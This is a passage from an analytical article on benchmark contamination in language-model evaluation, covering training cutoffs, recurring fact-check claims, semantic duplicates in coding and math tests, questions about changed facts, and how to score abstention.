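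This problem occurs in real benchmarks. *OracleProto* (2026), a backtest with 300 questions, assumes that nobody knows an outcome until its recorded resolution date. But for one question, about a race in Monaco, a report of the race was available the day before that date. The benchmark's rules allow questions whose outcome is settled but not yet public, which is sensible because neither a person nor a model could look those outcomes up.

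In fact-checking, a claim's publication date is a poor guide to whether the evidence needed to check it predates a model's training cutoff. For example, a BBC report about a walrus and cancelled fireworks was about three years older than the claim it settled. An evaluator would have to date the evidence instead, which takes more work.

The strictest option is to use only questions that opened after the cutoff, which also excludes questions people were already discussing in the training data. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) apply this rule, which removed 65 of their 120 questions for GPT-5.4 (cutoff August 2025). They could not apply it to Qwen3.5 397B because they had no cutoff date for that model.

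### Buffers and release dates

If the reported cutoff may be slightly too early, evaluators can leave a gap after it, and Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months. Evaluators can instead start from the model's release date, because a model whose parameters don't change after release cannot have trained on anything later.

Both options use up questions. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, about four months after its cutoff. An evaluator testing it on 5 December could use questions whose answers became public in:

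- the 219 days since the cutoff
- the last 128 days, with a three-month buffer
- the 93 days since the release.

If answers arrive at a steady rate, the buffer excludes 42% of the questions and using the release date excludes 58%. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so using the release date makes it about 1.5 times as wide as it would be with all the questions. If questions must also open after the release, none can run for more than 93 days, and Paleka and colleagues warn that skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to longer ones.

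For some models, the release date makes a long buffer pointless. Claude Fable 5.1 came out only about two months after its June 2026 cutoff, so a three-month buffer would discard a month of questions that are safe because they concern events after the release. Paleka and colleagues expected this in 2025, when they noticed that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. They also found that developers were replacing models faster, which leaves less time to collect questions before a model is out of date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a rapidly shrinking supply of clean questions for the best models. Re-Search did not test the newest models, because their training data might have included the 2026 conference papers in its benchmark.

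The release date is the safer choice if enough questions concern events after it. For models whose parameters anyone can download, it guarantees that the model was not trained on later events, since an evaluator can keep a copy from that day. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to trust that the developer has not updated it. Most developers give each version a fixed name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and evaluators should use and report that name. A buffer after the reported cutoff offers no such guarantee, but it is a reasonable compromise when the release was too recent to leave enough questions, especially if the evaluator first tests the model on unpredictable events from the weeks after that cutoff.

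## How many new claims can a model check from old knowledge?

Even if an evaluator knows exactly when a model's training data ends, old knowledge may be enough to check some claims made after that date. People recirculate rumours, and new claims often concern old events. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a comparison of models across languages, points out that a model's training data may already cover the event behind a claim made after the cutoff.

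The most direct estimate of how common this is comes from He and colleagues, who used 901 claims from late 2025. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, what the model wrote from memory closely matched the evidence that professional fact-checkers had used. These percentages are rough because the method measures how similar two texts are, which is only a proxy for what a model knows.

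### How often do claims return?

Some kinds of false claim return often. Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024) examined 1,204 political fact-checks by the Spanish organisation Newtral and found that politicians had repeated 24.8% of the false statements. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) describes fact-checkers in different countries debunking the same claims at different times between June and October 2020. One claim linked 5G phone technology to the virus.

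One would expect repetition in politicians' talking points and pandemic rumours. For fact-checks in general, the share that repeat a claim depends on how similar two claims must be to count as the same. *Lost in translation* (2023) matched fact-checks across languages with a similarity score. At the study's preferred threshold of 0.875, 11.7% of fact-checks shared their claim with at least one other. The share was 32.4% at a threshold of 0.8 and 7.1% at 0.9. Some of these matches are probably several organisations checking one viral post in the same week, so fewer claims will have returned after a long gap.

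*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that specific claims do not recur from one year to the next. The paper is mainly about whether AI agents act on false messages, but it also compares 4,298 English-language claims that fact-checkers reviewed in 2023 with 5,090 from 2024. It matches each 2024 claim to the most similar 2023 claim on the same topic, using a score that counts shared words, gives more weight to rare ones, and runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1. The closest matches averaged only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the topic, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 when the search was among claims on other topics. Between 1% and 5% of the 2024 claims had a match of 0.30 or higher.

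That conclusion is too strong for a method that counts words. "Town scraps fireworks so walrus can sleep" and "New Year display called off to protect marine mammal" could describe the same event, but they share no words and would score 0. Comparing only neighbouring years also misses stories that return after three years. And fact-checkers have little reason to write a second article about a claim they have already debunked, so their archives may understate how often it circulates. Studies of social media can instead follow the posts themselves. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) used about 2 million tweets on 123 fact-checked stories to study how falsehood and ambiguity affect whether a story reappears.

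Types of sentence clearly recurred in the comparison by Kanaan and colleagues. After reading the 2023 claims, they defined ten patterns, such as a photo or video that supposedly shows an event, a quotation attributed to someone, or an arrest for some offence. These patterns covered 23.4% of the 2023 claims and 28.2% of the 2024 claims. Broad topics also recur. In *Characteristics of Political Misinformation Over the Past Decade*, Schlicht (2024) sorted false statements from the US website PolitiFact by topic and found that some topics, such as mass shootings, came up in as many as seven of the years from 2011 to 2023.

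A familiar topic or sentence pattern can help a model predict the verdict on a claim even when it has no information about the event, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) counts 214,646 fact-checked claims, of which 76.3% were false, 4.3% were true and the rest were unclear. A model that has learned to label claims starting with "Video shows" as false will often be right without any information about the video.

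### Comparing a model's memory with the fact-checkers' evidence

Counting repeated claims also misses claims that nobody has made before but that follow from old facts. He and colleagues therefore tested what each model could produce from memory:

1. They gave the model only the claim and asked it to write a fact-checking article.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-Mini, picked out the sentences of evidence from this article and from the professional fact-checkers' article on the same claim.
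3. They paired sentences from the two lists, using each at most once, so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They then divided this total by the number of sentences in the fact-checkers' list.

Suppose the fact-checkers used four pieces of evidence, and the model's article has counterparts for three of them, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The fourth piece counts as zero because the model left it out, so the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 4, or about 0.53.

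The researchers calculated the score with three measures of similarity. METEOR mainly compares words, and the other two compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. The researchers flagged a claim as contaminated for a model if its score reached 25% on METEOR and 60% on both embedding measures.

They collected the 901 claims through ClaimReview, a shared format in which fact-checkers publish their verdicts, and called the set ClaimReview2025Q4. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on 491 claims from AVeriTeC, an established fact-checking benchmark. The newest of those claims dates from October 2020, so the fact-checks could have been in the models' training data. Every model scored lower on average on the 2025 claims, but only by 6 to 11 percentage points on the embedding measures. On one of these measures, GPT-5.2 averaged 65% on the old claims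 and 54% on the new ones. The small gap suggests that two articles about the same claim score fairly high regardless of what the model knows.

The table gives the share of the 2025 claims that the researchers flagged for each model. It also gives each model's score when it checked claims with web search, measured by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three verdicts. The last column covers 154 claims that were below the threshold on every measure for all six models.

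| Model | Reported cutoff | Claims flagged | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, not flagged | Macro-F1, 154 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1% | 57.7 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | October 2023 | 23.0% | 56.4 | 46.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | January 2025 | 22.9% | 61.1 | 52.5 | 50.9 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | January 2025 | 20.1% | 61.2 | 49.9 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | unknown | 20.3% | 54.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 |
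| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | unknown | 29.3% | 57.5 | 47.2 | 47.0 |

### Four claims that every model could match

He and colleagues describe four claims that passed all three thresholds for all six models. The simplest is about the walrus and the cancelled fireworks. The article written from memory gave the same town, year and reason as the BBC report that the fact-checkers relied on. A system with this knowledge can check the claim without a search if it recognises that the claim, which was made in December 2025 and mentions no year, refers to an event from 2022.

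Checking the claim about Barron Trump's Senate run requires combining his birth date with the minimum age for senators, which is 30. The article written from memory explains that he would be 22 at the end of 2028 and would not turn 30 until 2036. It matches the professional article because the fact-checkers also argued from his age.

Another claim, that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status, was true. The last was that UK residents over 60 could get a free television licence for life, but free licences are for people over 75 who receive a particular state benefit. A model can know that rule from training, but the rule could have changed between the model's cutoff and November 2025. The model's old knowledge gave the right answer only because the rule had not changed, and the model could not check that without a search.

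### Do the flags identify knowledge?

To test the method, two people with training in journalism or fact-checking judged 180 of the claims by hand. They agreed with each other on 97.8%. The automatic labels matched theirs on 75.6% of claims with one embedding measure and 82.2% with the other. That level of agreement can still leave many claims wrongly flagged as answerable from memory. If 20 of 100 claims were answerable from memory, and a measure labeled 80% of each kind correctly, it would flag 16 of those 20 claims and also 16 of the other 80, so half of its flags would be wrong. He and colleagues also used these 180 claims to choose the thresholds, so agreement on other claims may be slightly lower.

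Requiring all three measures to agree should remove many of the wrong flags but also miss some claims that the model could answer. The share of claims flagged depends heavily on the rule used. With a single measure, it ranges from 22% to 56%, depending on the model and the measure. Across all models and measures, 747 of the 901 claims (83%) reached the threshold at least once.

As the table shows, the researchers flagged more claims for GPT-4o-Mini than for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-4o-Mini's reported cutoff is almost two years earlier. This is partly because many of the relevant facts are old. A 2023 cutoff is late enough to cover the 1986 law, Barron Trump's birthday, the rule on television licences and the cancelled fireworks.

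This explains why the older model is not far behind, but not why it is ahead. Most of its lead comes from METEOR, which flagged 33% of claims for GPT-4o-Mini and 22% for GPT-5.2. On one of the embedding measures, GPT-5.2 had slightly more flagged claims. The older model may therefore write more like a fact-checker without knowing more. GPT-4o-Mini also picked out the evidence sentences, which could favour its own style. When the researchers repeated that step with GPT-5-Nano, average scores changed by less than 2.5 points, but they tested only the articles by GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.0-Pro and Qwen3.5, not those by GPT-4o-Mini.

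Qwen3.5 has the highest figure, 29.3%, but this is also the least certain evidence about old knowledge. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the model's training data may extend into the last quarter of 2025, so some of its matches could come from training text about the claims themselves. The four models with a reported cutoff range from 17% to 23%.

Even a correct flag justifies dropping a claim only if the test is meant to measure how well a system gathers evidence. In tests with other purposes, it is debatable whether deduction from old facts counts as "contamination."

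### Does old knowledge raise the scores?

Each of the six models scored higher on the claims the researchers had flagged for it than on the rest. The gap in macro-F1 ranged from 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 11.3 for Gemini-3.0-Flash. The drop on the unflagged claims was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The flagged claims may be easier to check. A law from 1986 has a Wikipedia article and decades of news coverage, while a rumour from last week may have almost no reliable sources. A system with no prior knowledge of either would probably do better on the law, because its searches would return better evidence.

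He and colleagues reply that both groups come from the same fact-checkers and the same three months. They also compared embeddings and found that claims from different groups were almost as similar (87.9%) as claims within a group (88.2% and 89.9%). This is good evidence that the groups do not differ much in topic or style, but we can learn little from it about how much evidence a search can find.

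The researchers added to the problem by flagging claims for which the model's article already resembled the correct fact-check. A model that has produced the right evidence, whether from memory, by deduction or by a lucky guess, is likely to reach the right verdict too. A better test would run a system that lacks the relevant knowledge on the same two groups of claims. If it also did better on the flagged ones, those claims would be easier for reasons other than memory.

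The changes in ranking are even weaker evidence. Gemini-3.0-Flash had the highest macro-F1 on flagged claims, and GPT-5.2 had the highest on unflagged claims. But the researchers flagged different claims for each model, so these rankings compare models on different questions. GPT-5.2's lead on unflagged claims is also tiny, at 52.8 against 52.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 52.5 for Gemini-3.0-Pro.

The set of 154 claims solves the first of these problems, because every model gets the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest macro-F1 on this set, 55.9. That is higher than its score on the claims flagged for it, although removing old knowledge should have lowered the score. With so few claims, chance could easily explain the increase. Only 19 of the 154 are true, so one more correct answer on these raises a model's recall for that verdict by 5 percentage points.

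The six models rank differently by accuracy on the same 154 claims, with Gemini-3.0-Flash first at 63.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2 fourth at 55.2%. Fact-checkers had refuted 105 of these claims, so a system that always answered "refuted" would be 68.2% accurate, better than all six models, but its macro-F1 would be only 27. Changing the measure affects the ranking at least as much as removing the flagged claims does.

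### Search queries written from memory

A system that searches for evidence can still use what it remembers, because the model has to decide what to search for. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied query expansion, in which a model first writes a short passage about the claim and the system uses this passage to search for real documents. The passage is supposed to be hypothetical. Even if its details are wrong, it should contain the kind of words found in a relevant document.

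The researchers tested seven models on three fact-checking benchmarks, including AVeriTeC. They counted a passage as matched if at least one of its sentences followed from the evidence that people had collected for the benchmark. On AVeriTeC, 37% to 68% of passages matched, depending on the model and technique. This standard is much looser than the one He and colleagues used, which compares the whole list of evidence.

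Query expansion improved average results on all three benchmarks, but the improvement was consistent only for claims with matched passages. In one AVeriTeC experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages and the system added them to a keyword search. Macro-F1 rose from 32.0 to 32.6 overall. It was 38.3 for claims with matched passages and 27.6 for the others.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the technique may be of little use for new or obscure claims. Their results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the score of 32.0 for ordinary search covers all the claims. The claims with unmatched passages may have been harder to begin with, and ordinary search might also have scored 27.6 or less on them.

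### Results before and after the cutoff

Older studies avoided having to judge what a model knows by splitting claims at the training cutoff. Their results conflict. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was right about 70.1% of items from before 2024 but only 48.7% of the newest ones. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2022, with and without web search. Even without search, accuracy tended to rise over the years and did not drop abruptly after the models' September 2021 cutoff.

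Quelle and Bovet suggest that later training on human feedback may have taught the models about recent events. A change in the claims could have the same effect on the results. Quelle and Bovet chose equal numbers of claims for each of PolitiFact's six ratings, but not for each year, and the mix of ratings PolitiFact gave changed over time. *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023) reports that journalists gave one of the two lowest ratings to 72% of statements from after June 2021, a very different mix from before.

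Plainly false claims are easier for models to check. Without search, GPT-4 correctly put 92% of claims with the lowest rating on the false side of the scale, but put only 52% of "half true" claims on the true side. As the share of plainly false claims grows, accuracy can rise even if the model has less information about each claim. Quelle and Bovet's main curve is also a one-year rolling average, which spreads any sudden drop over twelve months.

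In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) included claims from 2024 because the models were unlikely to have trained on them. The models had lower F1 scores for true claims and higher F1 scores for false ones than they did on earlier claims. The samples from 2013 to 2023 contained 25 true and 25 false claims per year, but for 2024 the researchers had 470 false claims and could find only 30 true ones.

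This imbalance alone could produce the result. Suppose a model labels 70% of true claims "true" and 70% of false claims "false", before and after its cutoff:

- With equal numbers of true and false claims, both F1 scores are 0.70.
- With 30 true and 470 false claims, the model correctly labels 21 claims "true", but it also labels 141 false claims "true". Its F1 score for true claims falls to 0.22.
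- Its F1 score for false claims rises to 0.81, because only 9 of the 338 claims it labels "false" are true.

The model's ability has not changed at all. Fontana and colleagues themselves mention the composition of the data as a possible cause.

### A balanced test across 25 quarters

*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) removed the imbalance. Its benchmark has 1,000 claims for each quarter from early 2020 to early 2026, half of them acceptable as stated and half false or misleading. The claims cover 54 languages, and many come with images or videos. Models rate each claim from −1 (unacceptable) to +1 (acceptable), and their error is the squared difference from the correct rating, averaged over all claims. Always answering 0, for "not enough information", gives an error of about 1. Rating a claim +1 when the correct rating is −1, or the reverse, gives an error of 4 for that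 claim.

The researchers ran eight models without search on 2,500 claims sampled from all the quarters. The average error rose from about 0.6 before the models' cutoffs to above 0.8 afterwards. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose on text-only claims, so the growing number of videos does not explain the increase. This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons that models do worse on claims from after their cutoffs, though error can rise for reasons other than a lack of memorised verdicts.

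Accuracy on the newest claims suggests that old knowledge helps more than an error of 0.8 would indicate. On the claims from early 2026, which are later than the cutoffs of all the models, Gemini 3 Flash put 81.4% in the right category without search. Always giving the same answer would get about 50%. Search raised its accuracy to 90.5%. Its error without search was 0.63 because its mistakes were often complete reversals. Other models were less accurate, such as GPT-5.2 with 42.0%, probably because they gave more ratings near 0, which count as wrong here.

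A model can reach the right verdict because a claim sounds implausible or because of its wording, so the 81.4% is not an estimate of how many new claims old facts can settle. Kanaan and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released in July 2024, to rate the credibility of items published from September 2024 onwards. On a scale from 1 to 7, it gave real news an average of 5.7 and false claims 3.6. Removing items with quotations, attributions or the names of US politicians hardly changed the gap.

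Wording is a particular concern in VERITAS because models wrote most of its true claims. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checkers' reviews concerned a claim that turned out to be acceptable, so Rothermel and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini models turn false claims into true ones, using the fact-checkers' explanations. Gemini models helped rewrite the early 2026 claims, so Gemini 3 Flash may have benefited from familiar phrasing. But Qwen 3.5, which had no part in writing the claims, got 69.8% right without search.

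The researchers checked for such shortcuts by comparing 147 original true claims with 300 rewritten ones. GPT-5.2 correctly judged 71.4% of the original claims and 66.3% of the rewritten ones, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly judged 88.4% and 83.7%. If rewriting had left obvious clues, accuracy should have been higher on the rewritten claims. But GPT-5.2's squared error was lower on the rewritten claims (0.46, compared with 0.58 on the originals), so its results are mixed.

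This check cannot rule out a shortcut based on the content of the rewritten claims. Suppose a false claim that a minister resigned in January is rewritten as the true claim that the minister stayed in office. A model that treats everything as unchanged since its cutoff would classify both versions correctly without any information about January.

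## Is an old fact or problem in new words a new test?

Old programming and mathematics problems can reappear in new words, just as old claims do. The training data may then contain everything a model needs to solve a problem, even if nobody had published the new wording before the cutoff.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. One of their examples involves a task from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems:

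- Test item: find the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a string such as 1000101.
- Training item: find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list.

Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first task into the second. The string becomes −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1. The largest sum is 3, and the part 000 has three more 0s than 1s. The definition is broad because a model that knows the method for sums still has to notice this conversion.

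### Why filters that match words miss them

Developers usually remove test items from training data by looking for documents that share a run of words with them. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, and the developers of K2-Horizon, a recent family of open models, use runs of 8. *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that this method misses items that someone has paraphrased or translated. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) gives a similar warning about the MATH benchmark, since people can post reworded versions of its problems online. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even after a filter has removed every exact copy, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data may still point to the answer.

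Another MBPP task is to write a Python function that calculates the volume of a sphere. One of its semantic duplicates, a function called VolSphere in another programming language, shares no run of eight words with the task. Searching for shorter runs would flag many unrelated texts, since programming exercises often begin with "Write a function to find the".

Spiesberger and colleagues ran filters described in published model reports, and some standard alternatives, on the semantic duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest website. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The model's developers had already filtered the data these duplicates came from, so the copies that are easiest to catch may already have been removed.

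### Searching a model's training data

The data belonged to Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything they trained it on. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of its pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text:

1. They converted each test problem and each piece of training text into an embedding.
2. For each problem, they took the 100 closest texts from each of five training datasets.
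3. They had one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each text was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger one, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck those it accepted.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem.

Checking so many texts per problem makes these shares sensitive to judging mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepted only 1% of unrelated texts, 63% of problems would seem to have a duplicate among 100 candidates, even if none did. Compared with the researchers' own labels, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, though the recheck should have removed some of these. Counting only the closest match, about 90% of MBPP problems and 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate, so the MBPP result is solid, while the CodeForces result depends more on the judges. The true shares may be higher, because the first judge missed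 some real duplicates and the search left out 99% of the pretraining data.

Only 10% of the CodeForces duplicates and 19% of the MBPP duplicates were paraphrases in the same language. In 63% and 43% of cases, respectively, the training item was a different problem that the same algorithm solves. Much of the skill in programming contests is recognising that a known algorithm fits an unfamiliar problem, so treating all these cases as contamination seems too strict. Translated or reworded copies are different because they leave the model little to work out.

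### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 further on semantic duplicates of one half, including worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested Olmo 3 on the original problems from both halves, and on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over.

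MuSR contains murder mysteries in which the model must identify which of two suspects is the killer. Its creators generated each story from a tree of facts, so the researchers could write new stories from the same tree or change branches that did not affect the answer. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It shows the most heavily altered duplicates for MuSR, paraphrases for ZebraLogic and alternative Python solutions for MBPP.

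| Benchmark | Before training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 (True Detective) |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 (ARC-Challenge) |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 (HumanEval) |

MuSR scores rose by 22 points on mysteries that had no duplicates in the new training data. The model had evidently learned to handle this type of story, since it could not have memorised the answers. Training on exact copies helped about as much. ZebraLogic scores hardly changed, and one combination of alterations lowered them by more than 8 points. But Olmo 3's original training data contained exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles, which makes that experiment hard to interpret.

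The researchers use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that reach other items in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains don't reach related benchmarks is weak. On True Detective, the benchmark they paired with MuSR, Olmo 3 scored barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The gain on MBPP did carry over to HumanEval, where the score rose by almost 12 points.

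The two halves of a benchmark may also overlap. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports near-duplicate questions within and across benchmarks, sometimes because a benchmark's creators wrote several questions from one document. One MBPP task is to check whether two lists share an element, and another is to find the shared elements.

A second experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They therefore added four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries to a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, the models scored higher on the other 125 mysteries than models trained without duplicates:

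| Model | Without duplicates | With duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

The rate is natural for MBPP, but the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The result for Olmo 3 is also less certain than the other two. After five passes, duplicates had made no difference on the other half, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The experiment shows that a few copies per problem can raise benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that 10 or 11 points is the typical inflation in commercial models.

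### New contest problems with older near-copies

Spiesberger and colleagues did not compare older problems with ones written after Olmo 3's cutoff. Their results still bear on dated tests, because a problem written in September can have a 2019 equivalent that its author never saw. The MuSR experiment suggests that practice on the same type of problem can be enough to raise scores, even without an equivalent. The researchers recommend regularly refreshed benchmarks because these are harder to duplicate. Refreshing a benchmark stops people from copying its items before the test, but it doesn't remove equivalents that already exist.

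*Seirênes* (2026), which describes a method for training models to reason, relies on dates in the usual way. It treats two American mathematics contests from February 2026, AIME and HMMT, as safe because the models it tests came out earlier. That is a good reason to think that the models' training data did not include those exact problems, but it may have included equivalent ones.

The previous year's contests did contain near-copies of older problems. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), whose *MathArena* tests models on contests soon after they take place, used an AI research tool to search the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar problems for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems.

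The new problems vary in how closely they match older ones. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The contest version adds only two steps, translating the notation and summing the answers, 21 and 49. Another AIME problem asks when n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). The older page listed for it concerns different expressions, so a model could borrow the method but not the answer.

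Balunovic and colleagues describe contest problems as new because organisers vet them for originality, but they also found that some were near-copies of older problems. They add that these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results. This is plausible for the strongest models. GPT-5 scored 95% on AIME and 88% on HMMT, a smaller gap than for the top 1% of human contestants, who scored 84% and 67%. Near-copies could matter more for a weaker model. If 8 of the 30 problems have older versions and the model solves only 10, most of those 10 might be near-copies. Evaluators could check by reporting scores with and without those problems.

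### Questions about facts that changed

Testers of factual knowledge can avoid old answers by asking about something that has changed. An early example is FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions that Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FreshLLMs* and undertook to update regularly. Some of the answers never change, such as the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II kept. Some change over several years, and some change within a year, such as Brad Pitt's latest film. A fourth group of questions contains a false assumption that the model should point out.

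A question about a recent event can have an old answer. When FreshQA was written, the most recent winner of the Emmy award for best drama series was *Succession*. It had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could answer correctly without knowing about the later award.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, exclude such cases. Their program builds questions automatically:

1. It searches Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates, for a value that changed after the model's cutoff. In 2023, for example, the footballer Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.
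2. It discards the fact if the value has changed back, as when a player returns to his previous team.
3. It finds a version of a Wikipedia article from after the change that mentions both Messi and the new team.
4. It asks which team Messi plays for and supplies the article with the question.

A model can still answer a question about an old event from memory after the question is reworded. Every phrasing of the question of which club Messi joined in 2021 has the same answer, Paris Saint-Germain. If the tester asks about his current team instead, the remembered answer is wrong. The tester can also recognise it as the old answer, which indicates that the model relied on memory and ignored the article.

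This happened more often after the cutoff. In a multiple-choice version, correct answers from Mistral-Nemo, an open model, fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the earlier scores. But the later questions also require the model to accept an article that contradicts what it learned in training, whereas the earlier articles agree with its training.

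The researchers overstate when they call their questions "strictly contamination-free", because people can learn of a change before it takes effect. Messi announced his choice of Inter Miami in early June 2023 and officially joined in mid-July, so the answer could have been in the training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of June. The multiple-choice options can also reveal the answer. For the Messi question, they were Inter Miami, Paris Saint-Germain, "Prime Minister of Romania" and "Unknown". A model can choose correctly without an article if its training data included his old team and it infers that the questions are about changes.

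### How to score answers a model cannot know

A model that never saw the answer and has no article or search tool can guess, deduce the answer from older facts or decline to answer. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well it handles this situation. In FreshQA, only a confident, definite answer earns credit. GPT-4 was right about no more than 15% of questions on fast-changing or recent facts, but it declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. Vu and colleagues scored those refusals as failures, although declining was often the best response for a model without current information.

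*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that ordinary right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess can only help. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and scoring as follows:

- correct answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: a penalty of t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above 0 exactly when p is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, the model loses 3 points for a wrong answer.

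Suppose two models without search are given 100 questions about recent events. The first guesses every time and gets 15 right. The second answers 10 questions by deduction, gets 9 right and declines the other 90. The first has the higher accuracy, 15% against 9%, but with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it scores 15 − 85 × 3 = −240 and the second scores 9 − 3 = 6.

However, models do not reliably follow such a rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 trivia questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. Moon also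 cites an earlier test in which four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than if they had declined every question. A high rate of declining therefore does not show that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong. Moon recommends also reporting which questions a model answers and whether its decisions change with the threshold.

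Testers can also score abstention directly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) treats a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest cutoff among the models. It measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision, the share of its refusals that were appropriate. Recall alone is not enough, because a model that declines everything has perfect recall. On these FreshQA questions, models that answered more accurately tended to be worse at declining.

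Before giving credit for refusals, testers should remove questions whose new answer a model can still work out, such as Messi's age. They should also accept, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, a reply that gives the old answer and warns that it may be out of date. Such a reply is honest and often more useful than a bare refusal.

How a refusal should count depends on whether the model had access to the answer:

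| Response | No search, and the answer cannot be deduced | An article with the answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A lucky guess, or training data from after the stated cutoff | The model probably used the article |
| Old answer, without a warning | The model failed to allow for its information being out of date | The model relied on memory over the article |
| Another wrong answer | A bad guess | The model misread the article or guessed |
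| Declines | The right response | A failure to use the article |

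## Can the choice of forecasting questions give away the answers?

In a backtest, testers choose the questions after the outcomes are known, and their choice can be a clue to the answers. A model can use that clue even if it has no search tool and its training data contains nothing about the event.

Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" This was a reasonable question in 2021, when she was 95. She died in September 2022, so a tester in 2025 could put the question to a model whose training data ends in 2021 and grade its answer. But she would not have turned 100 until April 2026, so the question could be graded in 2025 only if she had already died. A model that knows it is taking a graded test in 2025 can therefore deduce that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health.

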